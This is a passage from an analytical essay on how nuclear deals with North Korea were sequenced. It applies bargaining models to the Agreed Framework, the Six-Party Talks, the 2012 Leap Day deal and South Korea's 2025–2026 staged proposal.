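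### Indivisible steps, delay and rising prices

Some steps are hard to divide. A state either reveals the location of a secret enrichment plant or keeps it hidden, and a provider either recognises a government or doesn't. Schelling suggested attaching rewards or penalties to preparatory acts, even if those acts have no value in themselves. For example, a provider could reward the recipient when inspectors and their equipment arrive, before the recipient opens the plant. But this postpones the large step without making it smaller.

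It is better to take the large step while much of the exchange is still to come. In the open-ended example with a δ of 0.9, the rounds after the current one are worth 36 to each side, so a party would accept a loss of up to 36 on a single step to keep them. If the same step came last, it wouldn't be safe however small the loss, because there would be no later rounds to lose. This favours an early declaration of secret sites, though the recipient may resist, as North Korea did over special inspections.

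Long exchanges also give opponents more time to wreck the deal. If there is a 5% chance each month that an election, a scandal or a missile test will end it, a ten-month exchange has a 60% chance of being completed, while a forty-month exchange has only a 13% chance. Small steps need not lengthen the exchange if the parties can take them at shorter intervals, as they can with payments and shipments of material. But dismantling a reprocessing plant takes about a decade however the diplomats divide the job.

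A recipient may also demand more than the agreed benefits for the next step. In the ten-round example, the provider gives up 6 for a step worth 10 to it, so it would still gain if it gave up 9. If the recipient made it give up 10 in every round, the provider would lose its whole gain of 40. The recipient could even restart a frozen reactor and demand more benefits for freezing it again.

Two things limit a recipient's ability to renegotiate a step. It can trade away the demolition of a reactor only once, and reopening the terms of any step puts its gains from all later rounds at risk. The second limit works only if the provider is prepared to walk away, and a patient recipient may be willing to hold out, as Fearon's bargaining model implies. A recipient that demands more also makes the provider less reliable. If the provider has to give up 8 for a step worth 10, it will stay honest only if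 its δ is at least 0.8. A provider with a δ of 0.7 would have kept to the original terms but would cheat on the new ones.

### Payments that continue indefinitely

Spaniel's model of continuing concessions avoids the last-step problem because the provider never stops paying. A stripped-down version shows how large the payments have to be. Let b be the payment in each round, g what a bomb would bring the recipient in each later round, and k the one-off cost of building it. A recipient that builds keeps the current payment, then gets g instead of b from the next round on. It prefers the deal if

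b ≥ g − k(1−δ)/δ.

With g = 10, k = 30 and δ = 0.9, the provider must give the recipient benefits worth about 6.7 a round. That is less than the bomb is worth to the recipient, because the recipient also saves the cost of building it. If the bomb would harm the provider by more than 6.7 a round, both sides gain from the deal.

Here, unlike in the exchange of steps, patience makes building a bomb more attractive to the recipient, because a bomb is an investment with the cost at the start and the returns later. If δ rises to 0.95, the necessary payment rises to 8.4. A patient government may therefore be reliable in a mutual exchange but expensive for the provider to keep from building.

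Spaniel has shown that the arrangement can also fail if the provider cannot credibly threaten a preventive attack today but will be able to later. The recipient then expects the concessions to end once the threat becomes credible, so it has a reason to build a bomb while it is safe from attack. In his explanation of the Soviet bomb of 1949, the United States was too exhausted by the Second World War to attack, but Moscow worried that this wouldn't last.

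A provider that chooses continuing payments gives up the hope of permanent disarmament. Each payment buys one more round of restraint, so the provider never risks much money at once. But in any year, a successor government or a hostile legislature can stop the payments, or the recipient can resume its programme. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, by contrast, the steps are irreversible, so the restraint already achieved lasts even if the exchange breaks down halfway.

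### When in a programme states reach a deal

The recipient's progress towards a bomb also affects the benefits it demands for restraint. Bas and Coe predict that states reach deals early or late in a programme, but not in between. This prediction depends on what would happen without a deal. Their *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a rival that sees the programme only imperfectly and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. Because the rival's information is poor, the state may surprise it with a finished bomb, or the rival may attack a programme that is less advanced than it believed.

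They also conclude that delaying a programme or monitoring it better can encourage proliferation. One possible reason is that a rival with good information has less need to act early, which makes the early years of a programme safer for the state running it. So better monitoring may make a programme more tempting where there is no deal, even though it makes an existing deal easier to enforce.

In their theory of deals, *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe add that the two sides can agree only if they would otherwise face a damaging conflict. Bas and Coe found support in the historical record of deal-making over states' nuclear programmes for their predictions about the stage at which states make deals, how others punish cheating and how generous the terms are. The predictions do not cover the order of steps within a deal, so the test is no evidence that ten small exchanges last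 longer than one large one, or that giving benefits early works better than giving them late.

The theory does give a reason to choose the first step carefully. If the recipient's programme advances while the parties trade minor concessions, the recipient moves closer to the point where it can demand the better terms of a late deal. An early freeze would prevent this, even if the freeze is easy to reverse.

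*Nuclear Bargaining* (Reardon 2010), a doctoral thesis on North Korea, South Korea and Libya, offers evidence that bears more directly on sequencing. Reardon finds that inducements worked in all three cases, while sanctions worked only against South Korea, an American ally. Threats and sanctions against the other two led to escalation. He judges that sequential bargaining was effective with North Korea, and he also examines incremental, reciprocal concessions in the other two cases. But with only three cases, it is hard to separate the effect of small steps from the effect of offering inducements at all. The success with North Korea was also incomplete, because the resulting Agreed Framework collapsed eight years later.

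## Where did the Six-Party Talks' exchange break down?

After the Agreed Framework collapsed, North Korea, the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia tried to negotiate a replacement. The Six-Party Talks opened in Beijing in August 2003. In 2005 and 2007 the six governments agreed to trade nuclear restraint for fuel and political concessions, action for action. North Korea left the talks in April 2009.

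### Who should go first

The governments disagreed sharply from the start about the order of steps. In January 2003 President George W. Bush said he would consider a "bold initiative" of energy and farm aid if North Korea first verifiably dismantled its programme, according to Manyin and Nikitin's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2009), a report for the US Congress. Japan also wanted dismantlement before aid, and an account of the Japanese citizens North Korean agents had abducted in the 1970s and 1980s. North Korea wanted concessions before it gave anything up. China, South Korea and Russia preferred to match benefits with steps toward dismantlement.

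Washington softened its position slightly in June 2004, when it proposed that North Korea begin with a freeze. But the benefits North Korea wanted most, including a permanent security guarantee and an end to US sanctions, would still have come after the measures to dismantle its programme.

In September 2005, North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes, and the other five governments said they were willing to supply it with energy. The six agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action" (China's foreign ministry, *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks*, 2005), but they did not define an action, pair any steps or decide who would begin. They also left a power reactor for North Korea to be discussed "at an appropriate time".

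Within weeks they were arguing about the order again. North Korea said it wanted the reactor before it dismantled its weapons, and the United States refused. Kimball, in *"Getting Serious" About North Korea*, suggested that Washington cancel a military exercise to break the deadlock, then wait for North Korea to suspend work at Yongbyon. There was a precedent from 1991, when the United States withdrew its nuclear warheads from South Korea and the two Koreas then agreed to keep the peninsula free of nuclear weapons. But the Koreas put off agreeing on inspection rules, and North Korea resisted inspectors until Washington also suspended an annual exercise. In 2007 the six parties also put off agreeing on inspection rules.

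### The frozen money at Banco Delta Asia

Four days before the Joint Statement, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a "money laundering concern". It accused the bank of serving North Korean agencies and front companies involved in drug trafficking and other crimes. The bank froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and other banks cut back their dealings with the country, as Kerr recounts in *Initial Pact Reached to End North Korean Nuclear Weapons Program*. North Korea took this as proof of bad faith and boycotted the talks until December 2006, testing its first nuclear device during the boycott.

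The Joint Statement did not cover financial measures, so the Treasury had not broken any promise in it. But North Korea was worse off than before the talks produced any results, and the parties had not agreed on how to treat a penalty imposed for reasons unrelated to the talks.

In February 2007 the chief US negotiator, Christopher Hill, promised to resolve the matter within 30 days, but it took four months. Washington soon agreed to release the money, but banks were afraid to handle it. It reached North Korea only in June, through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a bank in Russia. North Korea would not shut down its reactor until the money arrived. A provider can evidently lift a financial penalty and still fail to deliver the benefit, because private banks decide for themselves whom to deal with.

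The sum was small compared with the cost of the fuel promised to North Korea. A press report cited by Manyin and Nikitin valued 200,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil at about $164 million in October 2008. At that price, the million tonnes the parties promised in 2007 would have cost roughly $800 million.

### What the parties promised in 2007

In February 2007 the parties agreed on a shutdown within 60 days and outlined a second phase, in which North Korea would disable its plants and declare its programmes (Nautilus Institute, *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement*, 2007). In October they set deadlines for that phase (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement*, 2007). They left dismantlement to a third phase and did not negotiate its terms.

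| North Korea's step | Counter-step | Due | Done | What undoing it required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down and seal Yongbyon, readmit the IAEA | First 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil | 14 April 2007 | July 2007, on both sides | Shutdown: weeks. Fuel: impossible once burned |
| Discuss a list of nuclear programmes | Talks on diplomatic relations and on lifting US restrictions | 14 April 2007 | Talks from March 2007 | Walking out |
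| Disable three plants at Yongbyon | A further 950,000 tonnes of fuel oil, or the equivalent | Plants: 31 December 2007. Fuel: no date | Plants: 8 of 11 steps by the end of 2007, and no more by April 2009. Fuel: 640,000 tonnes by March 2009 | Plants: six to twelve months. Fuel: impossible once burned |
| Declare all nuclear programmes | End of sanctions under the Trading with the Enemy Act; removal from the US terrorism list | Declaration: 31 December 2007. US steps: no date | Declaration and end of those sanctions: 26 June 2008. Terrorism list: 11 October 2008 | Declaration: impossible, since others had read it. US steps: a government decision |
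| Demolish the cooling tower (in neither agreement) | None | None | 27 June 2008 | About six months, or less without a new tower |

*The exchanges of the February and October 2007 agreements.*

The first exchange worked, though it was three months late. The Americans insisted that North Korea shut down its plants before it received any fuel, and the North Koreans insisted that the agreement specify the tonnage. Both got what they wanted, and South Korea shipped the oil the same month the plants shut down.

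The October agreement gave North Korea until 31 December to finish both of its tasks but set no deadlines for the providers. The United States promised only to act "in parallel with" North Korea. According to a State Department fact sheet, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Six Party Agreement on 'Second-Phase Actions' for implementing the Joint Statement* (2007), lifting the US restrictions would depend on the declaration and the disablement.

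The donors could hardly have delivered the fuel by the end of the year in any case. Jung (2007) reported in *N. Korean Energy Aid Talks Kick Off in Panmunjeom* that North Korea could store only about 200,000 tonnes a year. At that rate, 950,000 tonnes would have taken nearly five years. Officials considered giving North Korea credit notes that it could exchange for fuel when it had room. The notes would have recorded the debt, but North Korea would still have had to trust the donors to honour it. The donors instead supplied part of the aid as steel and equipment for power stations.

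The parties had agreed to match disablement at Yongbyon with fuel deliveries, but engineers could disable most of the site in two months, while delivering the fuel would take years.

### Matching fuel to disablement

North Korea began disabling the plants in November 2007 and finished eight of the eleven steps by the end of December. In January 2008 it complained that it alone was keeping the agreement. According to Kim's history of the 2008 talks, North Korea had reportedly received about 20% of the promised aid: 200,000 tonnes of fuel oil and some 5,100 tonnes of steel plate. In June North Korea said that 80% of the disablement was complete and that it had received 36% of the aid.

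| Date | Aid delivered | Disablement steps completed | Spent fuel rods unloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2008 | 20% | 8 of 11 (73%) | 25% |
| June 2008 | 36% (North Korea's figure) | 80% (North Korea's figure) | – |
| November–December 2008 | 60% | 8 of 11 (73%) | 63% |
| March–April 2009 | 69% | 8 of 11 (73%) | 80% |

*Aid as a share of one million tonnes of fuel oil or its equivalent, and rods as a share of 8,000, calculated from the tonnages and rod counts in Kim, Manyin and Nikitin, and the Congressional Research Service.*

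Counted by steps, North Korea was far ahead at the start of 2008. But the steps were very unequal. Cutting two of the four steam lines into the reprocessing plant counted as one step, and so did moving 8,000 spent fuel rods out of the reactor, which took longer than any other step. If progress is measured by the rods moved, the two sides were nearly level in early 2008 and again at the end of the year.

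North Korea deliberately kept its disablement work in step with the energy aid it received. It unloaded 80 fuel rods a day from the Yongbyon reactor at the beginning of 2008, 30 a day in February and 15 a day in November. At the November rate, the 3,000 rods still in the reactor would have taken more than six months to unload, compared with about five weeks at the original rate. Kim attributes the slowdowns of February, June and November to late energy aid. Manyin and Nikitin observe that China and South Korea also seemed to adjust their deliveries to the progress at Yongbyon.

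This part of the exchange worked much as the theory of small steps predicts. Both sides could count the fuel rods and the tonnes of fuel aid, so if one fell short, the other could hold back a little in response without abandoning the deal. The shortfalls slowed the exchange for over a year but did not end it.

Each of the five providers had agreed to supply 200,000 tonnes of the aid, but Japan refused to deliver any until North Korea dealt with the abductions. Unloading more rods would not have changed this. Unless someone replaced Japan's share, North Korea could receive at most 80% of the promised aid. Australia and New Zealand offered $10 million each towards the gap. By March 2009 the other four donors had delivered 86% of what they had promised, which was 69% of the total North Korea had been promised.

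In July 2008 the parties finally set a deadline for the fuel oil as well. They agreed to complete both the shipments and the disablement by the end of October, but missed that deadline.

### The declaration and the terrorism list

The declaration was harder to match with benefits step by step, because North Korea could not deliver it in small increments, as it could with the removal of fuel rods. Its first account to the Americans, in November 2007, listed about 30 kg of plutonium, while US intelligence estimates ran from 40 to 50 kg. The account also left out uranium enrichment and any help to Syria, where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor that September. Washington did not accept it as the "complete and correct" declaration North Korea had promised.

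In April 2008 Hill and his North Korean counterpart agreed to divide the declaration in two. North Korea would formally declare its plutonium, and in a confidential document it would "acknowledge" American concerns about enrichment and Syria without confirming them. In May North Korea handed over more than 18,000 pages of operating records going back to 1986. According to the Congressional Research Service, the press soon reported that US personnel had found traces of highly enriched uranium on the paper.

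North Korea submitted the formal declaration on 26 June, six months late, reporting about 38 kg of plutonium. The same day, Bush lifted the sanctions under the Trading with the Enemy Act and gave Congress the 45 days' notice that US law required before he could take North Korea off the terrorism list. North Korea demolished the cooling tower the next day, but the two sides never matched their steps so closely again.

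The State Department also announced a new condition that day. North Korea would come off the list only once the six parties had agreed on a verification protocol and inspectors had begun checking the declaration. In October 2007, the department had tied the delisting to the declaration and the disablement, without mentioning a protocol.

In July the parties agreed on the outline of a verification system with site visits, document reviews and interviews with technicians. The United States then proposed a protocol that would have given inspectors access on request to any site, declared or not, including military ones. China and Russia had reservations about such an intrusive plan. Hill himself argued against parts of it, according to Kim, but his superiors overruled him. North Korea rejected the protocol.

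The 45 days ran out on 11 August, and Washington left North Korea on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea stopped the disablement three days later. In September it barred inspectors from the reprocessing plant and told the IAEA it would introduce nuclear material there within a week. Hill flew to Pyongyang at the start of October and returned with an understanding on verification. On 11 October the United States removed North Korea from the list, and the next day North Korea said it was resuming the disablement.

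Each side had pressured the other with a step it could easily undo or withhold, and both had backed down. But North Korea had learned that threatening to restart a plant could bring a delayed benefit within weeks.

### When was sampling due?

The October understanding was partly oral. US officials reported that North Korea had agreed to let inspectors take samples. On 12 November North Korea denied this and said that the agreed procedures were site visits, documents and interviews, and Washington had no signed text to prove otherwise.

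Sampling was the most revealing procedure under discussion. Samples from a reactor and its waste can show how long the plant ran and how much plutonium it produced, so inspectors could have used them to check the figure of 38 kg. Suspicions of uranium enrichment had already arisen from dust found first on aluminium tubes that North Korea had supplied as evidence of its innocence, and then on the operating records.

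North Korea argued that verification belonged to the final phase of denuclearisation and that the October 2007 agreement did not require a protocol. But according to the Arms Control Association, a North Korean official said in November that the written agreement defined verification "at the phase of disablement", which suggested that North Korea might discuss sampling in the next phase. Kim thinks North Korea wanted to save the issue until it could get more in return.

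The United States argued that a declaration was of little use if nobody could check it. Washington had lifted one set of restrictions in exchange for the declaration and was about to lift another. If it left sampling until the dismantlement phase, it would have lifted both for a document that might be false.

Both positions make sense given what each side risked. North Korea could not take back what the samples revealed, while the United States could restore the terrorism listing, as it did in November 2017. If North Korea had allowed sampling in 2008, it would have given up its most valuable secret in return for benefits it believed it had already earned. If the United States had waited until the third phase, it would have had no assurance of ever getting samples, because the parties had not agreed on terms for that phase.

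A separate reward for sampling, such as a portion of aid due on the day the samples left the country, might have helped. A state could also reveal its secrets in stages, and researchers have since proposed encrypted declarations for this purpose. In December 2008 the diplomats instead tried vague wording. China's draft referred to "scientific verification procedures" and "international standards" without mentioning samples. Most delegations were ready to work with it, but North Korea was not. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that the two sides had agreed on about 80% of the protocol.

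### The fuel dispute and the expulsion of the inspectors

The State Department responded by announcing that the fuel would stop. "This is an action-for-action process," its spokesman said, as quoted in Ha's *US, Russia Strike Different Note on NK Fuel Aid*. The spokesman claimed the five providers had an understanding that no more fuel would go to North Korea without progress on verification.

Russia's envoy said that the statement "surprised us". The parties had just ended their meeting by agreeing to continue the energy aid and the disablement in parallel, and Russia completed its deliveries in January 2009. The providers had invoked "action for action" for three years without agreeing which North Korean action the fuel was for. Russia and China were supplying it in return for disablement, while the United States and Japan wanted to tie it to verification. South Korea hesitated over its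 next shipment of steel.

The US threat was also weak because the United States had no fuel of its own left to withhold. North Korea's envoy warned that his country would "adjust the speed of disablement" if the aid stopped. A North Korean source told the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun that disablement would go on for now because Chinese and Russian aid was still arriving. The work continued slowly, and by early April 2009 about 6,400 rods were out of the reactor, some 1,400 more than in November.

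The exchange ended over a rocket launch, which neither of the 2007 agreements covered. North Korea launched the rocket on 5 April 2009 and said it carried a satellite. The UN Security Council, which had demanded in 2006 that North Korea stop testing ballistic missiles, condemned the launch. On 14 April North Korea quit the talks and told the inspectors to leave. It tested a second nuclear device on 25 May.

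By then the United States had spent $146 million on fuel oil and $20 million on disablement, according to Manyin and Nikitin. It could not recover this money, but North Korea could restart its plants. Still, the deal had prevented the production of about 10 kg of plutonium, since the reactor could make about 6 kg a year and was shut down under monitoring for 21 months. North Korea did not run the reactor again until 2013, although it was building an enrichment plant in the meantime.

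### Who defaulted?

In North Korea's account, the United States defaulted first. North Korea had disabled most of Yongbyon, delivered its declaration and even demolished a tower without being asked. Washington then withheld the delisting over a condition that was not in the agreement. The fuel was always late, one of the five donors never sent any, and the Security Council punished a satellite launch.

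In the American account, North Korea missed its deadline by six months and then submitted a declaration that understated its plutonium and concealed its uranium programme. It agreed to sampling but went back on its word as soon as it was off the terrorism list. Critics of the deal in Washington believed that it had never meant to disarm and was only waiting for Bush to leave office.

The texts support North Korea on the delisting. The October agreement did not call for a verification protocol, and the State Department made one a condition only after it had the declaration. The United States had another reason to wait, because its 2007 fact sheet had also made the delisting depend on the disablement, which was unfinished. It chose to rely on verification instead. US officials maintained that the North Koreans had agreed orally that a declaration had to be verifiable to count as complete, but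 the officials produced no text showing this.

The evidence on the declaration favours the Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service, Hill told Congress that North Korea's submission included a letter denying that it had, or would ever have, a programme to make highly enriched uranium. A year later North Korea announced that it was starting to enrich uranium, and in 2010 it revealed an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. It described the plant as a source of reactor fuel, but a state could hardly have built such a plant without years of preparation, which the declaration left out.

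All three kinds of default occurred. The providers and North Korea both delivered late, and North Korea very probably deceived the others about uranium, then openly withdrew. Counting fuel rods against tonnes of fuel oil was a reasonable way to deal with the delays, but it could not expose an undeclared plant or settle a dispute about a rocket.

### The Leap Day deal

The next attempt was smaller. On 29 February 2012, after meeting American negotiators, North Korea promised to suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and work at Yongbyon, including uranium enrichment (Manyin and Nikitin, 2012, a later edition of *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*). It also agreed to readmit IAEA inspectors. The United States was to provide 240,000 tonnes of food aid.

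The two governments issued separate statements instead of signing a common text. Sixteen days later North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. It argued that a satellite launch was not a missile launch, while US officials said they had warned that any such launch would end the deal. The rocket failed in April, and Washington cancelled the food aid.

The quarrel repeated those of 2008 and 2009. The North Koreans disputed an oral understanding, and nobody had settled in writing whether a rocket launch was allowed. This time, however, the United States had not shipped any of the food and the inspectors had not arrived, so neither side had much to lose by breaking the deal, which lasted only weeks.

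### South Korea's staged proposal

Diplomacy stalled for years after the 2019 summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in Hanoi ended without a deal. In 2025 South Korea's new president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed returning to a staged approach. North Korea would first halt its nuclear and missile programmes, then reduce its arsenal and finally dismantle it, receiving political and economic concessions in return for each step, according to *South Korea's Lee tells AP he wants step-by-step approach* (Hyung-jin Kim, Associated Press, 2026). Lee argues that waiting for complete disarmament in one step is unrealistic because the arsenal keeps growing.

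In 2009 the Congressional Research Service estimated that North Korea had enough plutonium for four to seven weapons. In August 2026 Trump put the arsenal at 57 weapons, and some experts think it exceeds 100. A halt today would therefore prevent more new weapons each year than the 2007 shutdown did, but it would be harder to check. The six parties could monitor one small reactor, whereas a halt now would have to cover enrichment plants that outsiders may not know about.

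Kim Jong Un rejected the plan in September 2025 and said he would talk to the United States only if it dropped its demand for denuclearisation. Lee has continued to promote the plan. In June 2026 he said that Trump had agreed to consider putting a halt first and keeping denuclearisation as a longer-term goal (AsiaOne, *South Korea's Lee says Trump open to considering phased approach*, 2026). Earlier that month, North Korea had said the matter of denuclearisation was closed (The Korea Times, *N. Korea calls denuclearization an 'irreversibly finalized' matter*, 2026).

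Reordering the steps cannot resolve a disagreement over whether the deal should include the last one, dismantlement. If North Korea never intends to dismantle its weapons, a halt would be the kind of arrangement Spaniel models, in which the provider gives benefits every year in return for another year of restraint. That might still be worthwhile, but Lee presents the halt as the beginning of disarmament, and North Korea has objected to that goal more than to the timetable.

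North Korea's replies in the autumn of 2026 were no warmer. *Клоунада* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, reports that in October Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, dismissed Lee's latest appeal for talks as clowning and repeated that the North would close every channel to the South. In November she said that dialogue with Washington was possible but not necessary, and that there was no reason for it unless the United States abandoned its "hostile policy". Her examples of that policy included a recent pledge by the United States, South Korea and Japan to seek the North's complete denuclearisation, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea says dialogue with US option but not must* (2026). Trump had suggested that he might meet Kim Jong Un during his trip to Asia that month, but he went home without doing so, according to Euronews' *North Korea's leader highlights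 'sovereignty' after rebuffing Trump offer for talks* (2026).

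## What happened when the main benefit came last?

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea was to receive a modest benefit, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, in each year of its plutonium freeze. The main benefit, a pair of light-water reactors, was to come only at the end. Light-water reactors are a common type of power reactor, and inspectors can count and guard their spent fuel fairly easily. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to build the reactors, and aimed to finish the first by 2003.

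KEDO and North Korea agreed on the order of steps in a supply agreement that December. Lawrence sets the steps out in pairs.

| North Korea's step | The providers' step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the plants under IAEA monitoring | US letter of assurance, oil shipments, creation of KEDO | Carried out, though the oil often came late |
| Account fully to the IAEA for past nuclear work | Build a significant part of the first reactor, without its key nuclear parts | Neither side finished |
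| Ship 8,000 spent fuel rods abroad | Deliver the nuclear parts for the first reactor | Not reached |
| Begin dismantling the old reactors and reprocessing plant | Finish the first reactor | Not reached |
| Finish dismantling them | Finish the second reactor | Not reached |

*The order of steps under the Agreed Framework and the 1995 supply agreement.*

During the freeze, the providers risked little money. The oil cost about $117 a tonne up to July 1999, so a full year's supply cost a little under $60 million. In return, they got another year without new plutonium. Their main risk was the spent fuel, which contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs and stayed at Yongbyon under seal.

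North Korea's exposure grew more slowly, as its own two half-built reactors decayed. It would have peaked just after the IAEA completed its accounting. By then North Korea would have revealed how much plutonium it had made, and would have had only a partly built power station without nuclear parts in return. KEDO's members would also have been exposed, having spent billions of dollars on a building that produced no electricity.

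The schedule also risked delaying construction. The IAEA needed three to four years for its accounting, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. If inspectors had begun only when the nuclear parts were nearly due, the builders would have had to wait for the inspections to finish. Washington therefore pressed North Korea to cooperate early, but the agreement did not require it to.

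### Late oil and later reactors

In his letter of assurance, President Clinton promised, subject to congressional approval, to use the "full powers" of his office to see the oil and the reactors delivered. Republicans won control of both houses within weeks. Congress barred US funding for the reactors and in practice limited the money for KEDO to about $30 million a year. Secretary of State Warren Christopher had suggested that figure because he expected other countries to pay for the rest of the oil.

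Contributions for North Korea's oil were much smaller than hoped. By July 1998 the United States had contributed about $120 million, and 22 other countries and the European Union had together given $52 million. KEDO, the consortium supplying the oil, was in debt. The chairman of a Senate hearing put the debt at $47 million, and the State Department put it at $38 million. Almost nine months into its delivery year, KEDO had shipped 152,000 of the 500,000 tonnes due. The chairman said North Korea had responded by starting maintenance work at its reprocessing plant, and quoted its warning of "unpredictably serious" consequences (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework*, 1998).

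Oil shipments were more often late than missed. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, testimony from Congress's audit office, Jones (1999) reported that 1.9 million tonnes had arrived by July 1999, close to the promised yearly rate since late 1995. Shipments had become more regular as contributions rose and oil prices fell. But North Korea had started to hoard oil in tanks and open pits to cover the gaps between shipments, and by mid-1999 it had about 110,000 tonnes.

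The hoarding made it harder to check how North Korea used the oil, which was meant only for heating and electricity. KEDO's meters measured what seven power and heating plants burned, but nobody monitored the storage sites. When the meters at the largest user failed for three months in 1999, North Korea reported unusually high consumption there, then normal consumption once the meters worked again. State Department officials thought North Korea might have misused about 5% of the oil.

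The reactors fell much further behind. KEDO spent years preparing the site, broke ground in August 2001 and poured the first concrete in August 2002. By then the first reactor was unlikely to run before 2008. The causes of the delay included money, the dispute over whose reactors they would be, and North Korea's 1998 test of a long-range rocket, which strained relations with KEDO's members.

Washington was also slow to normalise relations. The two governments had agreed to lower trade barriers and open liaison offices, then exchange ambassadors. The liaison offices never opened, and the United States eased some long-standing sanctions only in June 2000. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright visited Pyongyang that October.

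### The uranium programme and the collapse

In the summer of 2002, US intelligence concluded that North Korea was building a uranium enrichment plant. According to an estimate quoted by the Arms Control Association, the plant could eventually make enough enriched uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. In November, the CIA thought the plant was at least three years from operating.

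The evidence made public at the time was thin. Pinkston notes that one intercepted shipment of aluminium tubing would have supplied a pilot plant of 100 to 200 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. *Did North Korea Cheat?* warned against risking a war over a worst-case reading of "limited, inconclusive intelligence". The enrichment plant that North Korea revealed in 2010 left little doubt that the country had pursued the technology, but did not show how far it had got by 2002.

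In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. He reported that they had admitted to the enrichment programme, which North Korea later denied. According to 38 North's *Bad History* (2017), they also offered to give up both enrichment and plutonium production in exchange for diplomatic recognition, a legal assurance that the United States would not attack, and an end to American obstruction of their economy. Kelly acknowledged three weeks later that they had suggested something similar, but his orders at the meeting were to read a prepared text and not to negotiate.

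Some officials welcomed the discovery. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, later wrote that it was "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework".

KEDO's board, which included South Korea and Japan, voted in November to stop the oil shipments. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and in January said it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. KEDO did not suspend work on the new reactors until December 2003, and it cancelled them in May 2006.

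Stopping the oil saved less than $100 million a year. The oil was easy to withhold, but North Korea had accepted it as compensation for the freeze, so withholding it put the freeze at risk. Washington stopped the oil in response to a uranium plant that was years from completion, and lost the seals on plutonium that North Korea could extract within months.

By the end, South Korea and Japan had paid most of the nearly $2 billion spent on the first reactor. North Korea had lost its half-built reactors but still had its small one and the spent fuel. The United States had spent about $400 million on KEDO, mainly for oil. It therefore had the least to lose from abandoning the new reactors, and it pushed hardest to end the deal.

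### Did North Korea cheat, or did the providers default first?

President Bush expressed the first view in March 2003, when he said that the United States had "honored its side of the agreement" while North Korea enriched uranium. The agreement's text partly supports him. The Agreed Framework dealt mainly with plutonium, but it also committed North Korea to take steps towards carrying out a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced enrichment. The 2003 date for the first reactor was a target rather than a guarantee, and the deal collapsed before that date arrived.

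Those who take this view also point out that the programme began before Bush was elected, so his hostility can't have caused it. The Carnegie Endowment reports that North Korea's chief negotiator had no answer when the Americans put this to him.

The opposite view is that the providers defaulted first. 38 North dates North Korea's turn to enrichment to 1997, after oil had arrived late, work on the promised reactors had gone slowly and there had been few moves towards normal relations. Pyongyang warned that year that it would not be bound by the agreement if Washington didn't keep to it, then began acquiring enrichment technology from Pakistan and elsewhere. It left the spent fuel under seal and its own reactor idle for another five years, although restarting either part of the plutonium programme would have been a faster way to a bomb.

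The timing makes it unlikely that North Korea signed the deal merely as cover for enrichment. Lawrence argues that when North Korea offered to give up its working plutonium programme in 1993, its uranium programme consisted of modest studies that it had set aside. It would have been trading its best route to a bomb for one that barely existed.

But the timing doesn't show that late benefits caused the enrichment. North Korea might have wanted a second route to the bomb anyway and waited until it found a supplier. It also kept the programme secret. If it had wanted to respond in kind to the delays, it could have openly slowed its own obligations, as it did with the fuel rods in 2008.

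Pollack (2003), in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, blames both governments. Senior Bush officials had acknowledged in 2001 that North Korea was meeting its obligations under the framework. But by 2002 each government was dissatisfied with the deal and could use the intelligence findings as grounds to leave it. Volpe concludes that providers should keep delivering benefits for as long as a deal lasts, so that the recipient has no excuse to break it. Prompt delivery would not have stopped a government determined to cheat, but it would have made that government's motive much clearer.

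Lawrence calls the uranium programme a hedge, meaning insurance against the deal's collapse. He argues that any sensible state would keep some insurance and that it may help to stabilise a bargain. This argument is stronger for capabilities both sides know about, such as the sealed spent fuel. If the provider finds a secret hedge, it can't tell it from preparations to break out of the deal and is likely to assume the worst.

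### Reactors meant to bind both sides

Lawrence sees the reactors as a step that would be hard to undo, partly because a need for electricity alone doesn't easily explain why North Korea wanted them. Coal-fired or oil-fired power stations would have been cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to its weak grid, and North Korea couldn't fuel or operate light-water reactors without foreign help. Yet it made the reactors one of its main demands, and the Americans made little effort to change its mind.

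He attributes the reactors' value to their high cost and the difficulty of running them without outside help. Construction accounts for about 70% of the cost of nuclear power, so the builders would have had to spend most of the money early and keep the plant running for decades to earn it back. A reactor also needs enriched fuel, trained operators, foreign expertise and international accident insurance. To connect the two reactors to the grid, North Korea would have needed foreign loans, which would have required changes in US law.

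Each stage would have given the providers a reason to continue. It would also have given them new leverage over North Korea, which would have depended on the reactors for much of its industrial power. To take plutonium from the reactors' spent fuel, North Korea would have had to shut them down and unload them, which satellites would have detected. The providers could then have withheld new fuel. The deal would therefore have had no true last step, because the exchange of fuel for restraint would have continued after North Korea had dismantled its old plants.

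Robert Gallucci, who led the American negotiators, told Lawrence that the North Koreans wanted the United States "on the hook" and that the project would have "hardwired" it in. This also explains why they cared so much about who supplied the reactors, since money from Seoul or Tokyo would do little to hold Washington to its promises.

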